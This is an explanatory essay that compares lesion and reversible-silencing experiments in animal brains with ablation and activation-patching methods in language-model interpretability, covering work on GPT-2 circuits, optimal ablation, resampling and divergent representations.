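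The light may have disturbed another area that the task depends on, as muscimol did in the finches. Or perhaps intact mice do use auditory cortex for this task, and another circuit takes over after the cortex is destroyed. In that case the lesion results are the misleading ones. Slonina and colleagues mention the argument that recovery from a permanent lesion shows that an area is permissive, but they think it likely that other circuits can take over from an instructive area too.

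### Three routes to recovery

Behaviour can recover through homeostasis, which best explained the finches' recovery. If the lost area was instructive, behaviour can recover through relearning or switching. In relearning, the animal learns the task again with circuits that did not perform it before. In switching, decision-making circuits start using task information that another circuit already carried.

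A simple model shows why an instructive area can have a backup and still cause a deficit when it falls silent. Suppose a decision circuit adds up two signals about a stimulus, $s_P$ from area P and $s_Q$ from area Q:

$$d = w_P\,s_P + w_Q\,s_Q.$$

If $w_Q$ is close to zero, silencing P removes nearly all of $d$, even though Q encodes the answer. The animal recovers if $w_Q$ rises. In relearning $w_Q$ then stays high, whereas in switching it stays high only while P's signal is missing.

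| Route | What changes | Is practice necessary? | Effect of brief silencing after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostasis | The excitability of areas that lost background input | No | None, unless excitability has drifted back |
| Relearning | Other circuits learn the task | Yes | None |
| Switching | Decision circuits use a signal they used to ignore | Possibly some | The deficit returns |

The last column is the most useful for distinguishing switching from the other two, but nobody can fill it in after a lesion because the area to be silenced has already been destroyed.

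### Silencing visual cortex for an hour a day

Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) set out to solve this problem in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, a study of the mouse's primary visual cortex (V1). Thirsty mice earned water by licking when a patch of moving stripes appeared in front of the right eye, and the team varied the contrast of the stripes. A mouse's detection threshold was the contrast at which its hit rate was halfway between its false-alarm rate and its best hit rate. A higher threshold means worse vision.

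They began with ordinary lesions, removing V1 on the left side from seven mice. Thresholds were much higher the next day. After seven to ten days they had fallen a long way, but they were still higher than before the operation. Removing a touch area instead did far less harm, so the surgery itself was not the main cause. The lesioned mice had also lost many neurons in the visual part of the thalamus on the same side, so the experiment cannot show whether the lasting deficit came from the missing V1 or the damaged thalamus. This kind of damage is hard to avoid, at least in hearing research, where Slonina and colleagues call degeneration in the auditory thalamus a hallmark of a successful lesion.

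The team then used light, which can silence V1 reversibly for a long time. In 13 other mice, they put a light-gated chloride channel into V1's excitatory neurons. Recordings from three mice showed that brief light cut responses to full-contrast stripes by 83%. Forty minutes of continuous light cut them by 76%, and activity returned to normal afterwards.

The experiment had three stages:

1. For six days, the light came on for about two seconds on a random third of trials.
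2. For the next six days, it stayed on for the whole session, which lasted 57 minutes on average. V1 worked normally for the rest of the day.
3. The light then went back to a third of trials. The analysis covers four days of this stage.

Between stages came a transition day, with one kind of silencing in each half of the session.

Brief silencing badly impaired detection. On the first transition day, half a session of continuous light brought no significant improvement. The mice had recovered by the end of the second stage. Their thresholds on the sixth day of continuous light did not differ significantly from their thresholds on unlit trials in the next full sessions that included such trials. The deficit came back in the third stage. It was already detectable in the second half of the transition session, and by the fourth day the mice did as badly on lit trials as they had at the end of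 the first stage.

The timing of their recovery is less clear. Quintana and colleagues write that the mice had largely recovered by the first full day of continuous light, and the p-values in their main text support this (p = 0.12 against unlit trials, p < 0.05 against lit ones). The legend of the corresponding figure roughly reverses these values, which would mean that the mice were still impaired that day. The comparison with the sixth day doesn't have this problem, so the mice do seem to have recovered, though "not significantly different" is a weak standard with 11 to 13 mice.

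### What the return of the deficit rules out

Brief silencing in the third stage greatly impaired the mice's performance. It should have had little effect if the mice had permanently relearned the task with other circuits, so this result rules out that kind of relearning.

Homeostasis is harder to exclude, because V1 was active for some 23 hours between sessions. Downstream areas might have become more excitable while the light silenced V1, then returned to normal between sessions. If so, the mice should have started each session of the second stage badly and improved during it, but their hit rates in the first fifth of a session matched those at the end of the previous one. If the adjustment instead lasted through a night of normal V1 activity, it should also have lasted through the few minutes between the two halves of the second transition session, but the deficit had returned by the second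 half.

On the first transition day, the mice were still doing badly after half a session of continuous light, which counts against the idea that downstream areas rebalance within the first few minutes of light. The mice seem to have needed some time or practice to find the workaround, and afterwards they could use it as soon as a session began. Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is the default source of information for this task and that the mice have a backup, which they stop using when V1 is no longer silenced.

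The experiment does not identify what compensated for the loss of V1. The team silenced only the left V1, so the right V1 may have helped, although the mice wore a patch over the left eye. About a quarter of the activity in the silenced V1 also remained, and the mice may have learned to use it better. The lesioned mice recovered a good deal without a left V1, which suggests that the remaining activity is not the whole explanation, but their recovery was incomplete.

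### When light does more harm than a lesion

O'Sullivan and colleagues tested mice sooner after an auditory cortex lesion than surgery usually allows. They implanted electrodes before training and later passed a current through them for 45 seconds to destroy the tissue. Five mice scored 96.3% before the lesion and 95.7% when they resumed the task, a median of four hours later. Strangely, their performance did not dip even in the first few trials.

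If homeostasis explained the good performance after lesions, four hours of silencing should also have given it time to work. O'Sullivan and colleagues silenced auditory cortex for that long in five other mice and then tested them with the light still on. Accuracy fell from 93.4% to 76.6%. The researchers suggest that injury triggers a rapid compensatory process that silencing alone does not. *Midbrain encodes sound detection behavior without auditory cortex* reports a similar contrast in a simpler task. Brief silencing impaired sound detection, but mice with lesions learned the task as fast as intact mice and did it equally well.

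Explaining the difference may not require a special effect of injury. The lesions destroyed only 57% of auditory cortex on average, so the mice may have managed with the rest, whereas the light should have reached all of it. The four-hour silencing was also incomplete. Its flickering light only halved spontaneous firing when tested in other mice at somewhat lower power. O'Sullivan and colleagues raise the possibility that a mouse does not use its alternative circuit as long as auditory cortex supplies some activity on which to base a choice. Slonina and colleagues similarly suggest that other areas may treat leftover activity as valid input even when it carries no information about the sound. Those areas may ignore destroyed tissue more easily because it sends no signals.

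Practice may explain why Quintana's mice recovered under continuous light and O'Sullivan's did not. O'Sullivan's mice spent the four hours in a holding cage and then did the task for about half an hour. Quintana's mice had not recovered after half a session either, but they practised under the light for six more days.

An earlier experiment on barrel cortex, the area that handles touch from the whiskers, also suggests that recovery depends on practice. Mice had to feel with one whisker whether a pole was within reach. Silencing barrel cortex with light or removing it impaired them, but the mice that had it removed were back to normal by the second session after the operation. Quintana and colleagues point out that this fits either a permissive barrel cortex or an instructive one with a quick backup. Mice that rested for three days after the operation still did badly in their first session,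 which is evidence against homeostasis, since time alone should have been enough. Mice that started the day after the operation improved abruptly between sessions, which doesn't look like learning the task from scratch. As O'Sullivan and colleagues note, recovery seemed to depend on the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper structure. The striatum could be the backup or a stage that every route to the response must pass through.

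Whether a backup exists also depends on the task. *Columnar Lesions in Barrel Cortex Persistently Degrade Object Location Discrimination Performance* describes much smaller lesions, of one or two barrels (patches of cortex that each serve a single whisker), or around 10,000 neurons. The lesions permanently impaired mice that had to judge where an object was, but not mice that only had to report whether one was there. Testing only detection would have suggested that the mice could do without those neurons.

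### Compensation while the neurons stay silent

Monkeys can compensate for a silenced area within a single session. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) studied the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where neurons stay active while a monkey plans an eye movement. Two earlier teams had inactivated LIP with muscimol and found little or no effect on decisions. Jeurissen and colleagues inactivated about 1.5 times as much tissue and followed the effect trial by trial.

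Two of their monkeys judged whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right, and two judged which of two spots had appeared first. All four answered by looking at a target on the left or right. In the first 100 trials after the team inactivated LIP in one hemisphere, every monkey chose the target on the opposite side less often than before. In most sessions, this bias faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone by 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also shrank from one session to the next. (The fourth received a drug that acts on an added receptor, in doses that varied too much to show a trend.)

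Recordings showed that the neurons stayed silent throughout. When the team offered treats on both sides at the end of a session, the two monkeys tested still strongly preferred the one on the unaffected side. The monkeys had compensated only in the task they had been practising, which is more like a change in how they made that decision than a general return of excitability. Averaging over a long session could easily have hidden LIP's contribution. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that a negative result from inactivation does not rule out a causal role.

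*Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes two scanning studies in which inactivating LIP raised activity in connected areas of both hemispheres. In one of them, the rise occurred on trials where the monkey chose the affected side despite its bias toward the other side. This fits the idea that the connected areas compensated for LIP, but a scan cannot show that the extra activity produced the choice.

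Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, found that the brain can compensate for suppressed neurons within a fraction of a second. They used light to suppress small clusters of neurons in MT, a visual area that responds to motion, while two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. Strong suppression biased the monkeys against the direction to which those neurons responded most. The bias disappeared over 10 to 40 minutes, although the neurons remained suppressed. Even early in a session, the bias appeared mainly when the dots and the light lasted less than about 350 milliseconds.

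This second result is puzzling. Long and short trials came in random order and began with equally strong suppression, so the monkeys could not have known in advance which kind they would get. Learning from reward is also unlikely to explain it, because the monkeys earned about 4% more on suppressed trials. Fetsch and colleagues speculate that downstream circuits detect something wrong with the suppressed signal and switch to other sources. When the same laboratory had earlier stimulated neurons electrically in one of these monkeys, the resulting bias lasted the whole session. The brain may compensate more easily for missing activity than for added activity, though the two experiments also differed in method.

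### The case for permanent lesions

Lesions allow more time for compensation than brief silencing does, but *Neuroelectrophysiology-compatible electrolytic lesioning* (Bray, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) argues that permanent loss can give stronger causal evidence. If a lesion disrupts a behaviour that then returns days or weeks later, the destroyed neurons contributed to it at the time but were not necessary for it. Brief silencing cannot show that they were unnecessary, because it ends before the rest of the brain has adapted. Long-lasting reversible silencing could, but it is hard to sustain. Even Quintana and colleagues kept V1 silent for only about an hour a day.

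In lesion studies, few researchers record from the surrounding neurons both before and after the damage. Bray and colleagues also address this practical weakness, with a device that makes the lesion by passing a current between two electrodes of the recording array. They made 14 lesions in two awake macaques, typically with 150 microamps for 30 or 45 seconds. Recording can resume within minutes, which should let researchers watch nearby circuits reorganise. The method would not prevent the kind of distant degeneration that Quintana and colleagues found in the thalamus.

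So a lasting lesion is better for testing whether an animal can manage without an area, while brief silencing is better for testing whether it normally relies on that area, provided the experimenter can rule out remote effects.

### How fast compensation happens

The speed of a recovery hints at its mechanism. When O’Sullivan and colleagues silenced auditory cortex for 20 trials in a row, accuracy dropped by 12% on the first trial and recovered substantially by the second. It then stopped improving, even in blocks of 200 trials lasting about 20 minutes. Recovery from one trial to the next, or within the 350 milliseconds of the MT experiment, leaves little time to build new connections and probably relies on existing ones. The monkeys improved over hundreds of trials, which is long enough for synapses to change strength, and the days and weeks after a lesion are long enough for larger reorganisation.

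A network with frozen weights can show only the fastest kind of recovery, in which something makes up for the ablated component during the same run, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. To reproduce the second stage of Quintana's experiment, a researcher would have to keep the component ablated and continue training the network.

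## What should replace an ablated activation?

Muscimol silences neurons, and neurons at least often fall silent on their own. An artificial network has no such neutral state. When a researcher sets a head's output to zero, later layers process the zero like any other value, and its effect depends on their learned weights. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for a network. Arora, in *The Hittite problem*, adds that "no information" may correspond to some vector other than zero.

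Even the instruction "set this head to zero" is ambiguous. In a transformer, a matrix mixes the outputs of all the heads in a layer before the layer adds them to the residual stream. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares zeroing a head's numbers before this mixing with zeroing the corresponding numbers after it, an easy coding mistake that removes part of every head's output. On a copying task, the effects of the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057 across heads, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. This mistake is easy to fix by zeroing before the mixing. Choosing a replacement value is harder, because no option is plainly correct.

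### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information that the original activation carried about the input, and spoofing inserts false information. With spoofing, later layers may process the input as if it were a different one, or the new value may contradict what other components have computed about the input, which can push later activations to values that never occurred in training.

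Suppose a classifier has only two possible inputs, $x$ and $x'$, with different right answers, and one component carries all the information that distinguishes them. Li and Janson measure loss by the KL divergence, which is zero when the ablated and intact networks give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. Pure deletion should make the classifier give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Inserting the component's activation from $x'$ during a run on $x$ instead makes the classifier give the wrong answer a probability of 100%, so the loss is infinite. Both interventions remove all of the component's information about the real input.

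To measure how much a network relies on the information in a component, a researcher needs to isolate the damage caused by deleting that information. But the output also reflects any damage caused when the rest of the network processes the replacement activation as valid input. Neuroscientists may face a similar problem after an incomplete inactivation, if other areas process the leftover activity as valid input.

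### The least damaging constant

Zero, mean and resample ablation all delete the same information. Li and Janson argue that if one of them does more damage than another, the excess must therefore come from spoofing. They propose optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant that does the least damage.

Let $L$ measure how far the ablated output is from the normal output. If a researcher sets component $A$ to the constant $a$ on every input, the expected loss is

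$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[L\big(M_A(X, a),\ M(X)\big)\big],$$

and optimal ablation uses the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, g(a).$$

No replacement that is independent of the input can do better. Call such a replacement $R$; it may be fixed or random. Because $R$ is independent of the input, learning that $R = a$ tells us nothing about which input the network received, so the expected loss in that case is just $g(a)$. The overall expected loss is the average of these values, and an average cannot be lower than the minimum:

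$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(R)\big] \;\geq\; \min_a\, g(a) = g(a^*).$$

The proof covers zero, mean and resample ablation. It doesn't cover patching from a matched counterfactual, because that replacement depends on the current sentence.

$a^*$ has no general formula, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They applied the method to the IOI task in GPT-2 small, ablating each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers in turn. For comparison, they used noising, with a counterfactual sentence that had random names in place of the originals.

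| Replacement | Average loss over all components | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's, for the median component | Rank correlation with noising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Noising | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

By this estimate, spoofing accounts for at least 89% of the damage that zero ablation does to the median component, 67% for mean ablation and 82% for resample ablation. These figures are lower bounds because optimal ablation may still spoof a little. This can happen because, if a component always carries strong and exact information, any constant that replaces it will carry false information about most inputs.

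Noising causes almost as little loss as optimal ablation for the median component, but its average loss is more than eight times as high, so a minority of components must account for most of that average. Li and Janson regard noising as the best of the older measures of deletion, and they count its correlation of 0.907 with optimal ablation as evidence for their method. That is reasonable evidence, but noising can also spoof, so agreement with it isn't conclusive.

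### Two toy cases

Two made-up networks show how the four ablations differ. In the first, an activation is 9 or 11 equally often, and the next step subtracts 10. In the second, the activation is −1 or 1 equally often, and the next step squares it. The loss is the squared difference between the ablated output and the normal one.

| Network | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
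| 9 or 11, then subtract 10 | 101 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 or 1, then square | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The subtracting network normally outputs −1 or 1. Zero ablation makes it output −10, which is wrong by 9 or 11, so the average squared error is 101. Mean ablation inserts 10, which makes the output 0. That is always wrong by 1, so the average squared error is 1. Resampling gives the right output half the time and is wrong by 2 the other half, so the average squared error is 2. The mean is the best constant to insert whenever the loss is squared error and everything downstream is linear.

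The squaring network always outputs 1. The component carries information (the sign), but the next step discards it, so a good ablation should leave the output unchanged. Resampling inserts −1 or 1, and the output stays at 1. Zero and mean ablation both insert 0, a value the component never takes, and the output drops to 0, a loss due entirely to spoofing. Arora warns that this could happen in real networks, where the mean of an oddly distributed activation may be a value the network has never produced.

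The subtracting network also shows why zero ablation is the hardest of the four methods to justify. If an engineer rewrites the network so that the component outputs −1 or 1 directly and the next step does nothing, it still computes the same function, but the loss from zero ablation falls from 101 to 1. The other three losses stay the same. The loss from zero ablation therefore depends partly on how a network stores its numbers. Mean ablation gives the same loss after any shift or rescaling of this kind, but not always after a nonlinear recoding. Resample and optimal ablation give the same loss after any reversible recoding.

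If engineers trained the network with dropout, which sets random parts of it to zero, later layers would learn to treat zero as a sign that a component is missing. Li and Janson think this would make zero ablation a more accurate measure of deletion but a less useful one. Retraining produces a different network from the one the researcher wanted to study. Dropout also favors spreading each computation over many components, which makes it harder to say what any one of them does.

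### Constant contributions and permissive roles

The loss of 101 has two parts. One unit comes from losing the difference between 9 and 11, and the other 100 come from losing the constant 10 that the next step expects. Any activation splits in this way into its average $\mu$ and its variation around that average:

$$A(x) = \mu + \delta(x).$$

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to explain why ablation methods give different results. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$.

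The constant term resembles a permissive brain area. Muscimol in Nif ruined the finches' songs by removing background excitation, and zero ablation can damage a network in a similar way. Mean ablation is more like replacing Nif with a device that supplies its usual average excitation, which no experimenter can do with any precision. The finches' brains rebalanced themselves, but a frozen network can't, so mean ablation does some of that rebalancing for it. If zero ablation causes damage and mean ablation doesn't, the component's role looks permissive.

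This is only an analogy, because silence is a physical state of a neuron and the background drive it removes is a real quantity, while an engineer can remove the constant 10 from the toy network by recoding it. The mean may also be an unnatural value, as in the squaring network, and then the damage from mean ablation does not show whether the activation's role is permissive or instructive.

The nearest thing to a test of the distinction in networks comes from Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, who ablate the same component in two ways and compare the results. In one run they set it to zero. In the other they swap in its activation from a different prompt. The logic is easiest to see when everything downstream is linear. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the component's contribution to the output and $\mu$ is now the average of that contribution, the expected squared errors are

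$$\text{swap: } 2\sigma^2, \qquad \text{zero: } \sigma^2 + \mu^2, \qquad \text{difference: } \sigma^2 - \mu^2.$$

Swapping a component's activation does more harm than zeroing it when the varying part of the component's contribution is larger than the constant part. Guo and colleagues call a component a content channel if swapping does more harm, and a substrate if zeroing does.

They tested GPT-2 small on factual prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", intervening at the last position only. Among the 24 attention and MLP layers, the first MLP layer ranked ninth by zero ablation but first by their method. Swapping in its activation from a prompt about where to find the Cologne Carnival moved "Yahoo" from the model's first choice to its 95th. The effect of a swap fell from 0.214 to 0.081 on their scale when the two prompts asked for the same kind of fact about different subjects, but only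 to 0.172 when they asked for different kinds of fact about the same subject. So this layer seems to carry information about the kind of fact the prompt asks for. The attention heads in layer 9 showed the opposite pattern, which suggests they carry information about the subject.

Zero ablation understated the importance of the first MLP layer relative to the others, even though it usually overstates the damage from deletion. Guo and colleagues note that the labels "content channel" and "substrate" hold only for the task, measure and method of choosing donor prompts used, so a content channel for one task may be a substrate for another.

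### Is the least damage the right standard?

Li and Janson assume that a constant can do harm by spoofing but cannot actively help. A trained constant might help, however, by changing how the rest of the network works. Similarly, a surgeon could replace a brain area with a stimulator and tune it for weeks until the animal performed as well as possible. The result would show how well the animal can do without the area's information, given the best available support, but not how much an untreated animal relies on the area.

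Li and Janson accept that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms that the network did not previously use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because a network that kept many spare mechanisms would waste capacity. But GPT-2 small, which they studied, has spare mechanisms for IOI in the form of backup heads.

*Causal scrubbing* describes, in its appendix, a hypothetical network trained with dropout that has three modules and normally uses M1 and M2. If M2 outputs zero, the network switches to M3 and does almost as well. Zero ablation of M2 therefore causes hardly any damage, and optimal ablation can cause no more, since zero is one of the constants available to it. Both results would suggest that M2 doesn't matter, although the intact network uses it. Resampling M2 would do real harm, because M2 would still be active but with the wrong contents. A lesion of auditory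 cortex may mislead in the same way as zero ablation.

Optimal ablation therefore gives a good estimate of how well the network could perform without a component's information. That performance is often a different matter from how much the network currently depends on the component.

### The case for resampling

The three-module example is part of an older argument for resampling. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposed a way to test a whole hypothesis about how a network performs a task. If the hypothesis implies that two inputs are equivalent for some component, the researcher may swap that component's activation between them. If a component is unimportant under the hypothesis, its activation may come from any other input. The researcher makes all of these swaps at once, and if the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

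Resampling requires a clear definition of "unimportant". Redwood Research proposes that the behaviour may depend on the usual range of a component's activations but not on which activation goes with which input. Resampling tests exactly this claim, because it keeps the usual range and breaks the link to the current input. Hardly any component would meet a stronger definition, under which later layers never read the component at all and replacing its activation with an enormous number would have no effect.

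The appendix makes three objections to zero and mean ablation. Both can insert values outside the natural distribution, the set of internal states that the network reaches on ordinary inputs. Both remove variation that the network may need, as in the three-module example. And their effect on performance can be arbitrary. Suppose a network that predicts a number gives higher predictions when an irrelevant component is set to its mean. Mean ablation then worsens performance on examples where the predictions are usually too high and improves it where they are usually too low, even though the component does nothing useful in either case.

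Li and Janson's figures show that resampling can still give the network false information, because the natural activation comes from the wrong sentence. They also argue that no ablation stays within the natural distribution. The neurons in a layer are so closely related that the values of the others usually almost determine the value of any one of them. Changing one nearly always produces a combination that never occurs on a real input, even if the new value is ordinary by itself.

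False information is less of a drawback when resampling is used, as Redwood Research uses it, to test whether a component is irrelevant. If the component is irrelevant, information from the wrong sentence should do no harm, so any harm counts against the hypothesis. Resampling is also a stricter test than optimal ablation. The proof above shows that if resampling does no damage, optimal ablation does none either, but the three-module example shows that resampling can do damage when optimal ablation does none. I would be wary of using resampling to measure *how much* a component matters, since a swap can do twice the damage of deletion even in a simple linear network.

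When researchers resample several components at once, they can take all the replacement activations from one other sentence, which keeps the activations consistent with one another, or take each from a different sentence. According to the appendix, both are reasonable experiments, but they test slightly different hypotheses, and using different sentences tests the more specific one.

### Gaussian noise or another landmark

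The same choice arises in denoising, where the researcher must corrupt the input before restoring a component. Meng and colleagues (2022) added random Gaussian noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower". They then restored parts of the network and concluded that the early-to-middle MLP layers play a large part in recalling facts. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with replacing the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum".

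Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token replacement on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. When they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, and token replacement produced a much weaker one. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high under noise. The two methods also identified different heads as important on the IOI task. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the noise results are illusory, and token replacement gave the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks.

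They suspect that noise disrupts the network's mechanisms as well as removing information. On normal IOI sentences, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the right name. With noise on the second mention of the repeated name, they gave 26% to the right name and 21% to the other name. This is weak evidence of disruption, because a network that merely lacked information about which name was repeated might also split its attention about evenly.

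In a second, more convincing experiment, Zhang and Nanda restored the middle heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. This recovered the full logit difference after token replacement (1.04, where 1 is normal) but only 0.49 after noise, so the noise must have done more than remove information. They recommend token replacement wherever a suitable substitute exists, but call their evidence about disruption tentative.

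Li and Janson later tried a third option, replacing the subject's vectors with a trained constant. Restoring five attention layers at the last position then recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability of the right answer, compared with up to 20.2% with noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% with noise. The higher peak is partly a result of the training, which chose constants that made each restoration work as well as possible. The lower average for layers 15 to 23 is more impressive, because the same training should have raised it too.

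### Circuit scores that change with the ablation

Researchers also check a finished circuit by ablating everything outside it and calculating how much of the logit difference is left. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for their IOI circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that this number depends heavily on details of the method.

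Wang and colleagues had mean-ablated whole components at particular positions in the sentence. Resampling instead lowered the score, as did ablating at every position. Ablating individual connections between components raised it, to a median well above 100% in the version that best matched the original hypothesis. Some other combinations gave scores below 0%. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the mean, and rose substantially when Miller and colleagues averaged the percentages for individual sentences instead of calculating one percentage from averages. Even with one fixed method, scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore average near 87% and still do far worse or far better than the full network on many sentences.

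Miller and colleagues then studied a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program, so they knew how it worked. At each position, the program outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One connection in the network supplies only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation removes this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Resampling replaces the position with an identical position, so the connection appears to do nothing. Three automatic methods for finding circuits, all of which used or approximated resampling, had earlier failed to recover the full circuit for this program. But the reference circuit was defined using zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues compared the methods with a reference circuit defined using resampling, all three got perfect scores.

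They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They recommend zero ablation for an IOI circuit that includes the mechanism for deciding that a name should come next, and mean ablation for one that only chooses *which* name. Every IOI sentence needs a name next, so the mean activation preserves that information.

This reply removes much of the apparent conflict between methods. It also applies to patching, because the choice of counterfactual determines which components an experiment can find. For this reason, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) fix one set of counterfactuals for everyone who uses *MIB*, their benchmark for interpretability methods. They point out that if a random name replaces one of the names in an IOI sentence, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one.

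But the reply doesn't justify every ablation. The two versions of the subtracting network do exactly the same task, yet zero ablation gives 101 for one and 1 for the other, and no choice of question about the task can explain that difference.

Recent papers often try several replacements. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses zero ablation for its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selects a set of heads once and tests it under eight combinations of replacement rules. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a score for how single ablations rank heads on IOI was 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.753 with mean ablation, and between the two with resampling and Gaussian noise. Many other papers still leave the choice of replacement implicit, according to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*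 (2026).

Trying several replacements is a safeguard only if researchers report all of them. In a pilot for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation often failed to separate different groups of heads, and the main experiments used zero ablation. The paper treats the results only as evidence of what happens under complete removal. But zero ablation may separate the groups better because it gives later layers more misleading input (spoofing), so a sharper contrast is a poor reason to prefer it.

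## Can an intervention give the right answer by a route the network never uses?

Li and Janson pointed out that a value can be ordinary by itself and still form an unnatural combination with the rest of the network's state. This applies to activation patching too. Later layers may then produce the answer the researcher predicted without using the mechanism that normally produces it.

### Natural parts in an unnatural combination

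Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a disc. Suppose a component computes two numbers, and on ordinary inputs of one class the pair always falls within a distance $r$ of the origin. The states $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on the edge of this disc. A patch that takes the first number from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ produces $(r, r)$, whose distance from the origin is

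$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r.$$

Both numbers are ordinary by themselves, but the pair is well outside the disc.

Grant and colleagues prove that the problem with the disc arises for every convex shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes. Patching one coordinate at a time can produce any combination of values that the coordinates take separately, so it always stays within the natural states only if every such combination is already natural. Real activations are too strongly correlated to fill such a box.

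Grant and colleagues then measured the divergence that three common methods cause in language models. To turn one condition into another, mean-difference patching adds the difference between the two conditions' average activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features, and researchers often replace the original activation with this reconstruction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of an activation to patch.

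In its simplest form, DAS looks for a single direction $v$ of length 1. If $h$ is the activation in the current run and $h'$ the one from another input, the patched activation is

$$\hat{h} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v.$$

The patch changes only the amount of $v$ in the activation. Gradient descent adjusts $v$, with the network's weights frozen, until the patched network gives the answers that a hypothesised mechanism predicts. Researchers then report how often it gives the predicted answer on new examples.

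Grant and colleagues compared natural states with 400 states from mean-difference patching, 2,000 autoencoder reconstructions and 1,000 states from a version of DAS that also learns how many directions to patch. They measured the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points in one set would have to move, on average, to match another set. For all three methods, the intervened states were further from natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other. They add that this does not make the methods' conclusions wrong.

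### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless if the later computation ignores it. If the next layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$, adding a vector $n$ from the null space of $W$ doesn't change the result, because $Wn = 0$ and so $W(h + n) = Wh$. Similarly, a later step that depends only on the sign of a number gives the same output for 7 as for 2, even if 7 never occurs alongside the rest of that state.

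Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious if it undermines the claim at issue, for instance by activating a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. They constructed a small example. Four numbers feed three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive, and the network answers "class A" if the three outputs add up to more than zero. On natural class-A inputs, the first or the second unit is active. On class-B inputs, none is. The third unit computes

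$$\max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4),$$

which is zero for every natural state. Adding the mean difference between the classes to one of the two class-B states gives $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1,\ -0.5)$. The network now answers A, as predicted, but the first two units output zero and the third outputs 0.5. For the other class-B state, the same patch works through the first unit, which natural class-A inputs do use. A researcher who looked only at the answers would count both as confirmations.

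In the same example, the average of the two natural class-A states, $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1,\ 0)$, produces a total of exactly zero, so the network does not classify it as class A. Mean-difference patching uses such averages as its target.

A patch can also work in one context and fail in another. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, and a signal from the surrounding context. Natural states lead to answer C only when that signal exceeds 1.25, but the state that activated the third unit leads to C once the signal reaches 0.75. An experiment that used only signals below 0.75 would not reveal this difference, and researchers cannot test every context.

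Whether a divergence matters depends on the claim. The third unit's response doesn't matter if a researcher claims only that adding this vector can make the network answer A, but it refutes the claim that the network normally recognises class A this way. Even a null-space divergence can undermine a claim about individual weights, because the products of weights and activations may change while their sum stays the same.

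The finches with muscimol in Nif had a related problem, because their intact HVC received input it was not adapted to. Unlike a frozen network, a brain can readjust to such input. The likely error also differs, because remote effects in the brain usually make a behaviour fail, whereas a hidden pathway can make a patch succeed, and researchers have less reason to question a success.

### A dormant pathway in GPT-2

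Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that DAS can find such successes in a real model. They explain the mechanism with a network that copies its input $x$. It computes three hidden values and combines them:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

The first value varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could change the output but is dormant, since it is always zero. The third carries the signal.

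Patching from input 5 into a run on input 1 along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden state from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the network's output for input 5, although the patch did not change $h_3$. The patch picked up the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected value and changed the output through the dormant value.

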